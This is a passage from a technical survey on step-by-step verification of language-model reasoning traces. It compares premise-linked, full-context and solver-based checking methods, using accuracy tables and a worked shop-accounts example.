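The wording of a step affects which call can catch the mistake. If #7 read "Crates bring $180" without the calculation, the arithmetic call would have nothing to check, and its prompt lets the model pass such a step. The logic call would have to catch the mistake by comparing the step with the question.

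Showing the question in every logic call also carries a small risk. When the verifier checks #8, its prompt contains both the question's statement that the shop sold five crates at $30 each and the premise that crates bring $180. If it rejected #8 because of this conflict, the program would report a second native error, even though the addition in #8 is correct. The instruction to assume that the premises are correct is meant to prevent this.

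### How much accuracy improved

Mukherjee and colleagues compared PARC with stepwise full-context checking on PERL, their set of 607 short solutions. The full-context verifier called the model once per step, giving it the question and everything written so far. The model labelled each step as "correct", one of two kinds of native error, or "accumulation error". The researchers merged the two kinds of native error when scoring because models often confused them. The table shows the share of steps that each model labelled correctly, averaged over solutions. In the premises columns, each model used links it found itself.

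| Verifier | GSM8K, full context | GSM8K, premises | MATH, full context | MATH, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 82% | 70% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% | 70% | 56% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64% | 79% | 65% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% | 81% | 68% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 72% | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 80% | 67% | 76% |

Accuracy rose in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and problem set. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on MATH.

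Accuracy fell on solutions with the right answer, which these averages don't show. On MATH, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 96% of the steps in such solutions correctly with full context but 78% with premises. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91% to 51%, and GPT-4o from 99% to 92%. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall on the easier GSM8K problems.

The loss on correct solutions matters more than the averages suggest, because two thirds of the PERL solutions contain a wrong answer or a planted mistake. With PARC, Llama 3.1 70B gained 15 points on MATH solutions that the solver had got wrong by itself and lost 18 on correct ones, so it would do better with full context if more than about 46% of the solutions were correct. GPT-4o gained 19 points and lost 7, which puts its break-even point at about 74%. If the solver were right nine times out of ten, PARC would lower GPT-4o's accuracy from roughly 94% to 90%. PARC may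 still be worth using if missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

### Where the improvement comes from

Mukherjee and colleagues also broke down the results by type of step, for GSM8K solutions that the solver had got wrong by itself.

| Verifier | What it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Full context | 97% | 61% | 12% |
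| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Full context | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Premises | 94% | 55% | 45% |

GPT-4o improved by 7 points on native errors and by 32 on accumulation errors. Judging from the reported overall averages, correct steps, native errors and accumulation errors each make up about a third of the overall score. With those weights, the gain on accumulation errors accounts for about 9.4 points of GPT-4o's 11.4-point overall improvement and the gain on native errors for 2.5, while lower accuracy on correct steps subtracts about half a point. For Llama 3.1 70B, accumulation errors account for 13.5 of the 16.2 points gained.

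So more than 80% of the improvement is on the label that the program assigns by following the links. Premise structure is useful here, but this isn't evidence that a verifier judges a step more accurately when given less text.

Even this use may not need links. A program could mark every step after the first native error as an accumulation error, unless the step contains a mistake of its own. This rule would label every step in the shop's accounts correctly. It would fail on a later step that doesn't depend on the mistake, such as a calculation of the tax on the boxes alone, but PERL's graphs are close to straight lines, with few such branches. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test this rule, so it's unclear how much the links improve on it.

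The full-context verifier also had a harder task and less helpful instructions. It had to check for every kind of error in one call, while PARC used two calls, either of which could reject the step. The verifier's system prompt included the instruction "Mark a statement as CORRECT unless you find a specific error" and limited the check to whether the current step was valid. A step like #8 is valid in that sense. The rest of the prompt defined accumulation errors but may have left it unclear how to label steps with them. This may be one reason the verifier recognized only 12% or 13% of these errors.

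The prompt for PARC's logic call sets a different default. It tells the model to accept a step if the step "can be directly inferred from the premises", so a step needs positive support to pass. Even if a verifier saw the same context as before, a stricter standard would make it catch more errors and reject more correct steps, which is what happened.

The change of prompts may explain why verifiers became less likely to accept correct steps with PARC. When Ling and colleagues hid the uncited statements without changing the prompt, the verifier mostly became more likely to accept valid traces. If hiding irrelevant text had the same effect in both experiments, something else must have lowered acceptance with PARC, and the change of prompts is the obvious candidate.

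### Checking one step at a time without links

*Graph of Verification* also describes a solution as a graph, but gives the verifier different context for different tasks. The verifier received only a single sum in one experiment and everything written before the step in the other.

The sums came from number triangles, which start with a row of four-digit numbers. Each later row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, until only one number remains. The researchers generated 500 triangles for each starting size and gave each triangle a 50% chance of having one digit changed in one of its results. Whole-trace verifiers had to find the first wrong sum in one call, while stepwise verifiers judged one sum per call. The F1 score here combines the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones in which the verifier located the first error.

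A triangle with eight starting numbers has 28 sums. On triangles of this size, Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle at once and 98.1 when it checked the sums one by one. With two starting numbers, there is only one sum, and the scores were 99.6 and 98.7 respectively. The model could add but didn't reliably check 28 additions in one response, even though its output appeared to do so.

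The single-sum case also shows how much a prompt can matter. Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.3 with the whole-trace prompt and 97.1 with the stepwise prompt. Both prompts covered the same sum, so splitting up the work can't explain the 15-point difference.

Links made little difference in this experiment because each equation already contains the numbers it adds. The planted errors were all in the results, so the verifier never had to look up a premise. If a solution had miscopied 22,218 from the row above as 22,281 and then added correctly, a verifier given only that equation would have accepted it. To catch the mistake, the verifier would need a link to the earlier result.

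The other experiment used ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions to maths problems. The solutions came from 12 models, and human annotators marked the first paragraph containing an error in each, if there was one. *Graph of Verification* treats each paragraph as a step and shows the verifier all the earlier paragraphs under the heading "Correct Preceding Steps". Checking stops at the first paragraph that fails, so the verifier has already approved everything it sees under that heading.

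One example is a solution to a problem about buying snowshoes for six dogs at $12 a pair. It correctly counts 24 legs but assumes that a pair covers one leg, so it buys 24 pairs instead of 12. The whole-trace verifier repeated the assumption and approved the solution. When the verifier judged the paragraph with that assumption separately, its output noted that a pair means two.

On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.7 with whole-trace checking, 66.5 with PARC and 75.2 with *Graph of Verification*. On GSM8K, the scores were 75.6, 74.1 and 80.3. *Graph of Verification* beat PARC by 6 to 12 points on both sets of problems with each of three sizes of Qwen2.5. The paper concludes that extracting minimal premises is too fragile for ordinary prose and that showing the verifier more context is safer.

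In this setting, though, the method uses no premise links. It checks each step with the full context, so its success is evidence for checking one step at a time but not for using the graph. If the comparison with PARC is fair, it is evidence against hiding context.

The comparison may not be fair, for several reasons. The PARC figures come from the PARC team's public rebuttal, because PARC's code wasn't available when the researchers ran their tests. PARC's MATH scores for the 32B and 72B models are also almost identical, including the same 53.9% on flawed solutions, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Finally, ProcessBench scores only the first error in a solution, so it can't count the errors that follow from it, where PARC made its largest gains on PERL.

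*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) also tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on ProcessBench, using one call per paragraph and including all the earlier paragraphs in each call.

| Method | Reported in | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | *Graph of Verification* | 59.8 | 49.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole trace | *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* | 63.8 | 47.5 | 35.9 |
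| Stepwise, full context | *Graph of Verification* | 78.1 | 72.7 | 65.2 |
| Stepwise, full context | *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* | 70.1 | 61.7 | 54.2 |
| Premises only (PARC) | *Graph of Verification*, from the rebuttal | 70.0 | 66.5 | – |

The two sets of whole-trace scores are similar, but the stepwise scores differ by 8 to 11 points. PARC trails one version of stepwise full-context checking by 6 to 8 points, ties with the other on GSM8K, and beats it by about 5 points on MATH. Details such as telling the verifier that the earlier steps are correct seem to matter as much as the choice between full context and premises. All three stepwise methods in the table beat whole-trace checking.

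### Reasoning models as verifiers

Most of the verifiers so far were ordinary models, but *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* also tested reasoning models. The scores below are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench. Its solutions average about 7.6 steps, so checking a whole trace eight times and taking a majority vote requires about as many calls as checking each step once.

| Verifier | Whole trace, once | Whole trace, vote of eight | Each step, once | Each step, with voting |
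|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 45.0 | – | 60.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Checking each step separately raised the ordinary model's score by 15 points, but raised the scores of the two strongest reasoning models by only 3 to 5. Much of that smaller gain comes from the extra computation. For the 32B DeepSeek model, a majority vote over eight checks of the whole trace did almost as well as checking each step once. On the GSM8K problems, the same model scored slightly lower when checking step by step (80.3) than when checking the whole trace (83.9).

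A reasoning model probably gains less because it already works through the solution piece by piece while it thinks. The researchers did not tell it what each step depends on, but it may work this out for itself. If so, supplying the premises would also help it less than it would help an ordinary model. The study didn't test this, since its stepwise verifiers always saw all the earlier steps.

Even at the best of these scores, many errors are missed or attributed to the wrong step. Repeating the stepwise checks and taking a vote added 3 to 9 points, so some of the checker's remaining mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Premise links wouldn't necessarily fix those.

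### Removing false steps instead of irrelevant ones

Earlier text can mislead a verifier if it is irrelevant or wrong. PARC removes irrelevant steps but keeps a wrong one if the current step relies on it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES, which instead shows the verifier all the given statements and every earlier step that passed its own check, whether or not the current step needs them.

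Since the verifier can be unsure, ARES works with probabilities. Let $\mathcal{E}(P, s)$ be the verifier's estimate of how likely it is that the statements $P$ support the step $s$. The program goes through the solution many times. In each run it keeps a step with a probability equal to the verifier's estimate, and otherwise drops it from the context for later steps. If $P_k^{(i)}$ is what remains before step $s_k$ in run $i$, the score of $s_k$ after $N$ runs is

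$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{E}\!\left(P_k^{(i)}, s_k\right).$$

Suppose the verifier gives #7 in the shop's accounts a probability of 20%. In about a fifth of the runs, #7 stays in the context, and the takings of $276 in #8 follow from it. In the other runs, nothing supports the $180, so #8 scores near zero, and its average over all the runs is about 0.2. The tax and the remainder depend on the wrong takings, so they get low scores in the same way, without any links between steps. But #7 and #8 have the same low score, so the scores don't show which of them to repair.

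Using random runs instead of a single verdict limits the damage from false alarms. If the verifier gave a sound step an 80% probability of being correct, later steps would lose that premise in only a fifth of the runs.

You and colleagues compared four amounts of context on four datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. PRMBench pairs correct solutions with altered ones, and DeltaBench contains very long traces. The researchers built the other two. ClaimTrees consists of chains of abstract rules, and CaptainCookRecipes consists of cooking steps that need certain ingredients and earlier steps. They removed a rule or an ingredient from each problem in these two sets, which makes every step that relies on it unsound. The scores are F1 averaged over sound and unsound steps.

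| What the verifier sees | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trace in one call | 0.643 | 0.381 | 0.628 | 0.530 |
| One step and the given statements | 0.484 | 0.594 | 0.619 | 0.589 |
| One step and everything before it | 0.596 | 0.699 | 0.491 | 0.428 |
| One step, the given statements and earlier steps judged sound (ARES) | 0.640 | 0.708 | 0.903 | 0.633 |

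On DeltaBench, checking one step at a time made a large difference, but removing doubtful steps added almost nothing. On PRMBench, ARES did somewhat better than using the full context but no better than checking the whole trace. You et al. explain that errors spread less in these natural datasets and that the labels don't always mark the steps an error spreads to.

The large differences are on the artificial data. In one ClaimTrees example, the solution has derived AZ and applies a made-up rule, "AZ → SG", followed by a rule from the problem, "SG → C6". When the verifier was shown everything before each step, it rejected the step that used the made-up rule but gave the next one a perfect score. ARES gave both steps a score of zero, matching the dataset's labels.

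C6 does follow from SG, so the full-context verdict on it isn't really a misjudgment. The step is an accumulation error, and a program with premise links could have marked it as one after the verifier approved the inference. ARES's lead on ClaimTrees therefore resembles PARC's lead on PERL, since both methods track inherited errors and the baselines don't.

This explanation fits the results of a test in which each method chose between a correct solution and an altered version of it. When they chose by the score of the last step alone, ARES picked the correct solution 66% of the time and the full-context verifier 24%. When they chose by the average score of all steps, the full-context verifier did at least as well as ARES, at 79% against 73%. An early mistake lowers the average whether or not the method tracks which later steps it affects. But the last step may follow validly from a wrong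 earlier step, so its score reflects the mistake only if the method tracks that dependence.

You and colleagues also varied the ClaimTrees problems to see which kind of bad context did more harm. They made some chains longer, which lets an error spread further, and added branches irrelevant to the conclusion to others. The other methods got worse in both cases, but more so with longer chains. When they inserted an invalid step that no later step used, all the methods did equally well. For this verifier and these puzzles, a false statement that later steps relied on did more harm than irrelevant statements.

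### How much context a verifier needs

A verifier can also have too little context. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof into blocks before checking it. To measure what the rewriting contributed, the researchers also had the verifier check the original steps one by one, with either the whole solution or only the problem statement as context. With only the problem statement, the verifier did worse on both of the study's measures, however many times it repeated the check, and it had no way to recognize an error inherited from an earlier step.

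This is expected, because a verifier that sees only the problem can't judge a step that builds on earlier results unless it derives those results again. The scores in You et al. show the same pattern on natural solutions, where a verifier that saw only the given statements did about 0.11 worse than one that saw everything earlier. These results show the risk of missing links, but they aren't evidence against premises-only checking with complete links, because the verifiers that did worse didn't see the earlier results that a step used.

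The best evidence for hiding irrelevant steps is still the 12-point gain in the Natural Program tests. Miao and colleagues' 6-point gain is weaker evidence. Both experiments used GPT-3.5 on short solutions, and such a weak model may have been unusually easy to distract. PARC's tests used better models but also changed the prompts and the number of calls, so they don't isolate the effect of hiding steps.

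A stronger test would use a current reasoning model, vary only the context, and include a condition that replaces the premises with randomly chosen earlier steps. It would also have to score native errors separately, so that labels assigned by following the links couldn't account for the result. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses a baseline with a similar purpose. The baseline checks a proof in small steps without tracking dependencies, but keeps the full method's later prompts, which have the model reflect and confirm flaws. This separates the effect of small steps from the effect of the method's structure, but the structure includes more than the choice of context.

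Such a test would be most informative on long traces. Near the end of one, a verifier with full context may read hundreds of unnecessary statements, including results the model has since abandoned. Distraction should do the most harm there, but missing premise links should also do the most harm there.

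## Checking steps with a program or a logic solver

If a step and its premises are in a formal language, a program can check whether the step follows from them, so no verifier model has to judge the inference. A model usually still has to put them into that language, either while solving the problem or by translating the finished text.

In the usual test, taken from the study of human-cited premises, a logic solver checks whether the negation of the step contradicts the cited lines.

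### Two steps of the shop's accounts in symbols

Let $n$ be the number of crates, $p$ the price of a crate, $B$ the income from the boxes, $C$ the income from the crates, and $T$ the income from both.

| | #7: Crates bring $180 | #8: Takings are $276 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited lines | $n = 5$, $p = 30$, $C = n \times p$ | $B = 96$, $C = 180$, $T = B + C$ |
| Opposite of the step | $C \neq 180$ | $T \neq 276$ |
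| Can all of these be true? | Yes, if $C = 150$ | No |
| Verdict | Does not follow | Follows |

For step #7, the solver also supplies the correct figure. A second test, with $C = 180$ in place of its opposite, has no solution, so the cited lines contradict the step. For the unsupported $15 delivery charge, the solver would find solutions in both tests.

The equations $C = n \times p$ and $T = B + C$ are not in the accounts. A reader infers them from the phrase "5 crates at $30 each" and the word "takings", but a translator has to write them out. Without the first equation, even a correct total of $150 would fail the check.

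### Why a solver still needs the links

Extra premises never make a sound step fail a solver's test, but they can make an unsound step pass. Statement #2 puts the crates' income at $150 and #7 puts it at $180. A solver given both would find its input contradictory whatever the next step was, so it would accept takings of $276, $1,000 or any other amount.

One remedy is to keep bad steps out of the solver's input. In *VeriCoT*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step into logic, and the solver Z3 checks it against everything established so far, without using citations. *VeriCoT* reports any step that contradicts the earlier material and leaves it out. If a step is consistent with that material but unproved, the model proposes missing premises.

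This shows whether a statement is true given the problem, but not whether the solution's argument for it is valid. In a correct version of the shop's accounts, a solver given every earlier line could derive the tax from #1, #2 and #3 without using the takings, so it would accept the right tax figure even if the solution gave a bad reason for it.

*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) uses premise links to prevent such shortcuts when translating mathematical proofs into Lean 4, a language in which a program can check proofs. A model first builds the premise graph, then writes each step as a separate lemma that can use only its own premises, and a prover model tries to prove each lemma. Without the graph, the prover derived one problem's third lemma from the first, although the original proof derived it from the second.

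On 184 undergraduate theorems, Cabral and colleagues' method scored 0.545 out of 1, compared with 0.123 for translating the whole proof at once and 0.072 for translating one step at a time with all the earlier steps available. The score is higher for faithful translations that Lean accepts, but a step gets zero if its premises differ from those in the original proof. Cabral and colleagues count the premises as matching whenever their method enforces its graph, so part of its lead comes from how they defined the score.

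The separate lemmas also help explain failures. If the prover can't prove a step, it tries to prove the opposite. It would succeed for #7, which points to a mistake in the accounts. If it can prove neither, the method attributes the failure to the prover.

### What a pass means in different step languages

Some programs check something weaker than whether a step follows from its premises. In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) had GPT-5 solve GSM8K problems by writing a short program that lists the given numbers, the operations and the answer. Each operation lists the values it uses, so the program contains the premise links. Each value also has a type, such as a count or an amount in dollars. The approach draws on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches logical proofs with well-typed programs.

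A well-typed program can still calculate the wrong thing. For example, multiplying 12 boxes by the $30 price of a crate gives an amount in dollars, which is the correct type, but the amount doesn't correspond to any of the shop's income.

Perrier's relaxed test requires valid inputs for at least 30% of the operations and a path from the given numbers to the answer. The strict test requires valid inputs and units for at least 80% of them, as well as consistent numbers, so a program that passes may still contain an invalid step. GPT-5 wrote three programs for each of 199 questions, and the method chose the most common answer among the programs that passed, or gave no answer if none did.

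| | Relaxed test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one passing program | 70.4% | 56.3% |
| Questions answered correctly | 69.8% | 54.3% |
| Passing programs with the right answer | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Failing programs with the right answer | 40.9% | 42.4% |

The baseline, in which GPT-5 gave only an answer, scored 19.6%. This is implausibly low, since GPT-4 scored about 87% on GSM8K in the SelfCheck tests of 2023. Perrier mentions that the model's outputs were often cut short, which may have removed many of the baseline's answers. The 50-point gain is therefore poor evidence of how much the types help.

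A vote over all the programs, whether or not they passed, is a better comparison. It scored 35.7%, so by this measure selecting programs with the relaxed test added 34 points. But the results for individual programs cast doubt on this gain too. They cover 1,200 programs, although three for each of 199 questions makes 597. Of the 1,200, 63.5% had the right answer. At that rate, at least 45% of questions would have at least two right answers out of three, so a plain vote should have scored higher than 35.7%.

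The relaxed test produced an answer for 140 questions, and 139 of those answers were right (first two rows of the table). Nearly all the lost questions were ones the method declined to answer. Some of this accuracy probably comes from selecting easier questions, whose programs are simpler to write correctly. The relaxed test also rejected 33% of the programs that had the right answer, and the strict test rejected 38%.

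*PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Non-Axiomatic Logic, which allows uncertain conclusions. A statement such as "robins are a kind of bird" has two numbers, one for how often the evidence supports it and one for how stable that estimate is. Small Qwen2.5 models read a problem in ordinary language and write each step as two premises, a rule and a conclusion. A reasoning engine then works out every conclusion the rules allow and compares the model's conclusion with them.

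A step can pass this check even when its premises don't guarantee its conclusion. For example, given that robins are birds and penguins are birds, the rules allow the conclusion that robins are penguins, with reduced confidence. The models also struggled with the format. On two-step problems with invented terms, fewer than 20% of answers were valid in many settings, even under fairly loose thresholds. Two thirds of the marks for a conclusion depend on its two numbers, so poor arithmetic may explain some of the low scores.

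### Dividing the work between a program and a model

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, use a program where they can and a model elsewhere. Their language has four kinds of step:

- An *assume* step introduces something from the problem, such as the tax rate. A model checks that it is consistent with the problem.
- A *compute* step contains an expression such as 5 × 30, which a program evaluates.
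- A *deduce* step names its premises and a form of inference. A model judges whether the claim follows from those premises.
- A *conclude* step gives the answer. A model checks it against all the earlier claims.

A program also checks that each step cites only earlier statements, and that the solution obeys any constraint expressed as a formula, such as a rule that a robot must avoid a certain square. When a check fails, the model that wrote the solution receives an error report and tries again, up to five times.

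The table gives results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, which wrote, translated and checked the solutions. Natural Program, the citation format of Ling and colleagues, relies on a model for every check.

| Task | No checking | Natural Program | VeryTrace | Calculation checks done by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 81% |
| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 68.3% | 89.3% | 62–71% |
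| Working out family relationships | 36.0% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 3% |

The large gain on family relationships can't come from mechanical checks, because there were hardly any on those problems. Zhong and colleagues also tested a version in which a model made every check. It solved 86.7% of the 300 planning problems, compared with 90.3% for the full system and 60.3% without checking. The program therefore accounts for only a small part of the improvement on planning. The rest comes from some combination of the explicit steps, the model's checks and the repeated attempts. On AIME, the version without the program scored 83.3%, no better than the score without checking, but it differed from the full system by only two problems out of 30.

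Weaker models also improved. Llama 3.3 70B's score on AIME rose from 3.3% to 26.7%, but the much stronger Qwen model translated its solutions and explained its errors. In a separate test on GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, the checker accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

### What a chain of proved steps guarantees

In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang and colleagues use a solver to decide which steps earn a reward during training. Each step names its premises and a rule, and can cite only the problem's premises and earlier steps that passed. If the shop's accounts were in this form, #8 would fail because it cites #7, which would already have failed. The check would therefore reject accumulation errors as well as native ones.

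A step earns a reward of 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if its format is right but it doesn't follow from its premises, 0.3 if it follows but misapplies the rule or adds nothing new, and 1 if it passes every check. Without the check for new content, a model could collect rewards by repeating its premises, which always follow from themselves.

Zhang and colleagues prove a conditional soundness theorem for such chains: if every step that the answer depends on follows from the lines it cites, then the answer follows from the problem's original premises. The proof takes the steps in order. The first step can cite only original premises, so it follows from them. Each later step cites only original premises and steps already shown to follow from those premises, so it also follows from the premises.

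The theorem assumes that:

- the formulas faithfully represent the text;
- the original premises don't contradict one another;
- the links contain no loops and lead only to original premises or earlier steps;
- the software that reads the formulas, solves them and checks the rules works correctly.

The last formula must also match the answer option that the model selects. The theorem would have little value without the second assumption, because contradictory premises prove every answer. The theorem doesn't require the cited premises to be minimal. It also doesn't require the model to name the right rule, since a conclusion can follow from the cited lines by a different rule.

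This distinction affects how to read the training results on ProverQA, a set of logic problems:

| Model | Steps that follow, before and after | Steps that also apply their named rule correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% → 54.7% | 9.2% → 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% → 70.2% | 18.9% → 41.2% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 82.6% → 95.0% | 52.5% → 87.3% |

The first two models learned to apply the rules they named correctly much more often, but drew valid conclusions only slightly more often. GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model, improved substantially at both.

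The links had a separate effect on accuracy. When the answer is right, training gives credit only to the steps it depends on. Without this restriction, accuracy on hard problems fell by 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.0 for Qwen3-8B. Removing the solver's reward instead lowered accuracy by 7.0 and 2.4 points, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues also checked their solver, Z3, against a second solver, cvc5, and against GPT-5.5. The two solvers agreed on all 30,934 steps for which they reached a verdict. GPT-5.5 judged a sample of 2,000 steps, given only the cited lines and the conclusion. It agreed with the solvers on 1,952 of the 1,957 sampled steps that the solvers had decided.

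A strong model given the right premises as clean formulas was therefore nearly as accurate as a solver. A solver still gives repeatable verdicts and a proof, but replacing the model with one would correct few verdicts on short inferences like these. Finding the right premises and translating them correctly are probably larger sources of error.

### Mistranslations and missing premises

The theorem's first assumption is the hardest to guarantee. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty because their problems already state the premises as formulas. Their comparison of solvers can't reveal a mistranslation, because all the solvers received the same formulas.

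In the shop's accounts, a translator could silently correct #7 to $150, so the formula would pass while the text stayed wrong. It could also make a sound step fail by calling the takings $T$ in #8 and $R$ in #9, because the solver would treat them as unrelated quantities. *VeriCoT* reduces this risk by giving the translator the names already in use and letting it add a new one only when those aren't enough.

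One of Perrier's examples shows a sound solution failing this way. Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. GPT-5's program labels the 60 as a count instead of dollars, so the strict test rejects the subtraction, even though the total of $940 is right. The problem gives the 60 in dollars, so the mistake is in the label, though Perrier presents it as invalid reasoning that the units exposed. The unit rules can also reject good steps when the labels are correct. They forbid dividing by a dollar amount, which would rule out dividing $96 by $8 to find the number of boxes.

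Zhong and colleagues try to keep the solution from influencing the translation of the problem. A model first lists the facts, assumptions and constraints without seeing the solution, and only then translates the solution. However, in the second prompt, they tell the model to add any further assumptions the solution relies on. The later check tests only whether an assumption is consistent with the problem, so the $15 delivery charge could pass.

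They also had a model rate 400 translations for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when the checker's verdict on the solution was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. They conclude that translation quality directly affects verification, but such a small difference is weak evidence. Either translation errors caused few of the wrong verdicts, or the ratings did not reflect the errors that caused them.

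Missing premises also cause many failures. When *VeriCoT* could not add premises, only 3.3% of traces passed on ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic puzzles, 2.9% on biomedical questions and 0.6% on tax-law questions. Adding premises raised these figures to 45.2%, 25.3% and 15.2%. But a judge model rated 16% of the commonsense premises for the tax questions unacceptable, so some traces may have passed only because the translator supplied a bad premise.

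Li and colleagues face a similar problem with premises that are supposed to come from the question. Their engine can't trace a premise back to the question's text, so a valid inference from an invented fact gets a full score unless someone notices that the fact was invented.

### How much reasoning the programs could check

The studies measure coverage in different ways, and most don't separate failures of translation from failures of reasoning.

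| Source | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Responses with readable formal steps | 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Steps in those responses that the software could process | 98% |
| Perrier | Questions with a program that passed the relaxed or strict test | 70% or 56% |
| *VeriCoT* | Traces in which every step passed, on logic, biomedical and tax-law questions | 45%, 25% and 15% |
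| Zhong and colleagues | Calculation checks that a program could do, on AIME and family relationships | 81% and 3% |

Coverage was highest where the premises were already formulas and the model had to write its steps in the same language. Even there, the software couldn't process 654 steps. Most of these contained formulas it couldn't read, and another 128 cited a line that didn't exist.

Most of the traces that failed the check in *VeriCoT* still had the right answer. The model answered 80.0% of the tax-law questions correctly, but only 15.2% of its traces passed, and 87.0% of those had the right answer. A pass was less informative for biomedical questions, where 84.3% of the passing traces had the right answer, compared with 81.4% of all traces. Accepting only passing traces would discard three quarters of the biomedical answers and raise accuracy by about 3 points.

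None of these figures covers the long thinking of a reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues check the formal steps that a model writes after its thinking, and Zhong and colleagues have the model write its solution as small numbered steps before they translate it. A translator working on the thinking itself would also have to handle abandoned approaches and temporary assumptions. If it recorded "suppose the number is even" as a fact, a later proof that the number is odd would create a contradiction, and every step after that would pass because any statement follows from a contradiction.

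## Tracing which errors reach the answer

A checker that has judged every step still has to decide whether to accept the trace. Ling and colleagues reject a trace if any step fails. Another option is to reject it only if the answer rests on a failed step, meaning that the premise links lead back from the answer to that step. Let $W$ be the steps with native errors, and let $\mathrm{Anc}(a)$ be the answer $a$ together with every statement behind it. The two rules accept a trace under these conditions:

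$$\text{any-error rule: } W = \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{ancestor rule: } W \cap \mathrm{Anc}(a) = \varnothing$$

Both rules reject the shop's original accounts, because the answer depends on #7. They give different results when the model corrects itself, as it did in the long-trace version of the accounts. The model first wrote $180 for the crates (A) and $276 for the takings (B), then wrote that 5 × 30 is 150 (E) and corrected the takings (F). Steps C and D, a comment and a plan, contain no claim to check. Suppose the model then calculates the tax (G) and the remainder (H).

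| Step | Text | Premises | Status | Does the answer rest on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #6 | Boxes bring $96 | #1 | correct | yes |
| A | Crates bring $180 | #2 | native error | no |
| B | Takings are $276 | #6, A | accumulation error | no |
| E | 5 × $30 is $150, not $180 | #2 | correct | yes |
| F | Takings are $246 | #6, E | correct | yes |
| G | Tax is $49.20 | #3, F | correct | yes |
| H | $156.80 is left | #4, #5, F, G | correct | it is the answer |

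The any-error rule rejects this trace because of A, although the answer is right and follows from correct steps. The ancestor rule accepts it, but only if the program follows premise links alone. If the program also followed the "attack" link from A to E, it would treat A as part of the argument for the answer and reject the trace over a mistake the model had fixed.

The links also show when the model makes a correction but doesn't use it. If it wrote E but still calculated the tax from $276, the answer would depend on A and B, and the ancestor rule would reject the trace. A checker that disregarded every mistake followed by a correction would accept it.

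### What false alarms do to a long trace

The any-error rule penalizes long traces severely. The table shows how often a sound trace passes, again assuming that false alarms are independent.

| Steps that must pass | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 91 | 0.9% | 40% | 91% |
| 456 | less than 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 63% |

The last row matches the average length of QwQ-32B's AIME traces. If the answer depended on a fifth of the steps, only about 91 steps would have to pass under the ancestor rule. That helps a lot at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but at 5% the rule would still reject nearly every sound trace. Real false alarms probably cluster on confusing steps, so more traces would pass than the table shows.

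Some process reward models are trained with the any-error rule. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assumes that every step after an error inherits it, so it labels the trace as wrong from the first error onwards. On a trace like the shop's, it would label E to H as part of a failed solution.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured how three reward models handle corrected mistakes. They collected two sets of solutions with right answers, one with no wrong steps and one with wrong steps that the solver later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93% and 59%, and MathShepherd-PRM-7B accepted 79% and 27%.

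As a remedy, Yang and colleagues have a language model label each step after an error, without using links between steps. It labels a step wrong if it builds on the error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach. They trained a reward model on 1.7 million samples labelled this way and used it to choose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem by the score of the last step. It chose a right answer 81.6% of the time, against 77.8% for the best existing model. So a model that reads the whole trace can learn some of what the ancestor rule calculates, though it doesn't show which earlier steps led to its score.

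### How many errors reach an answer

Lee and colleagues used their graphs to sort errors into three groups. An unused error supports no answer, a neglected error supports a right answer, and a propagated error (which they call "faithful") supports a wrong one. For the three reasoning models, they report that 79.6% of errors were unused, 6.0% neglected and 14.4% propagated.

These figures are plain averages over six combinations of model and question set, and the combinations vary:

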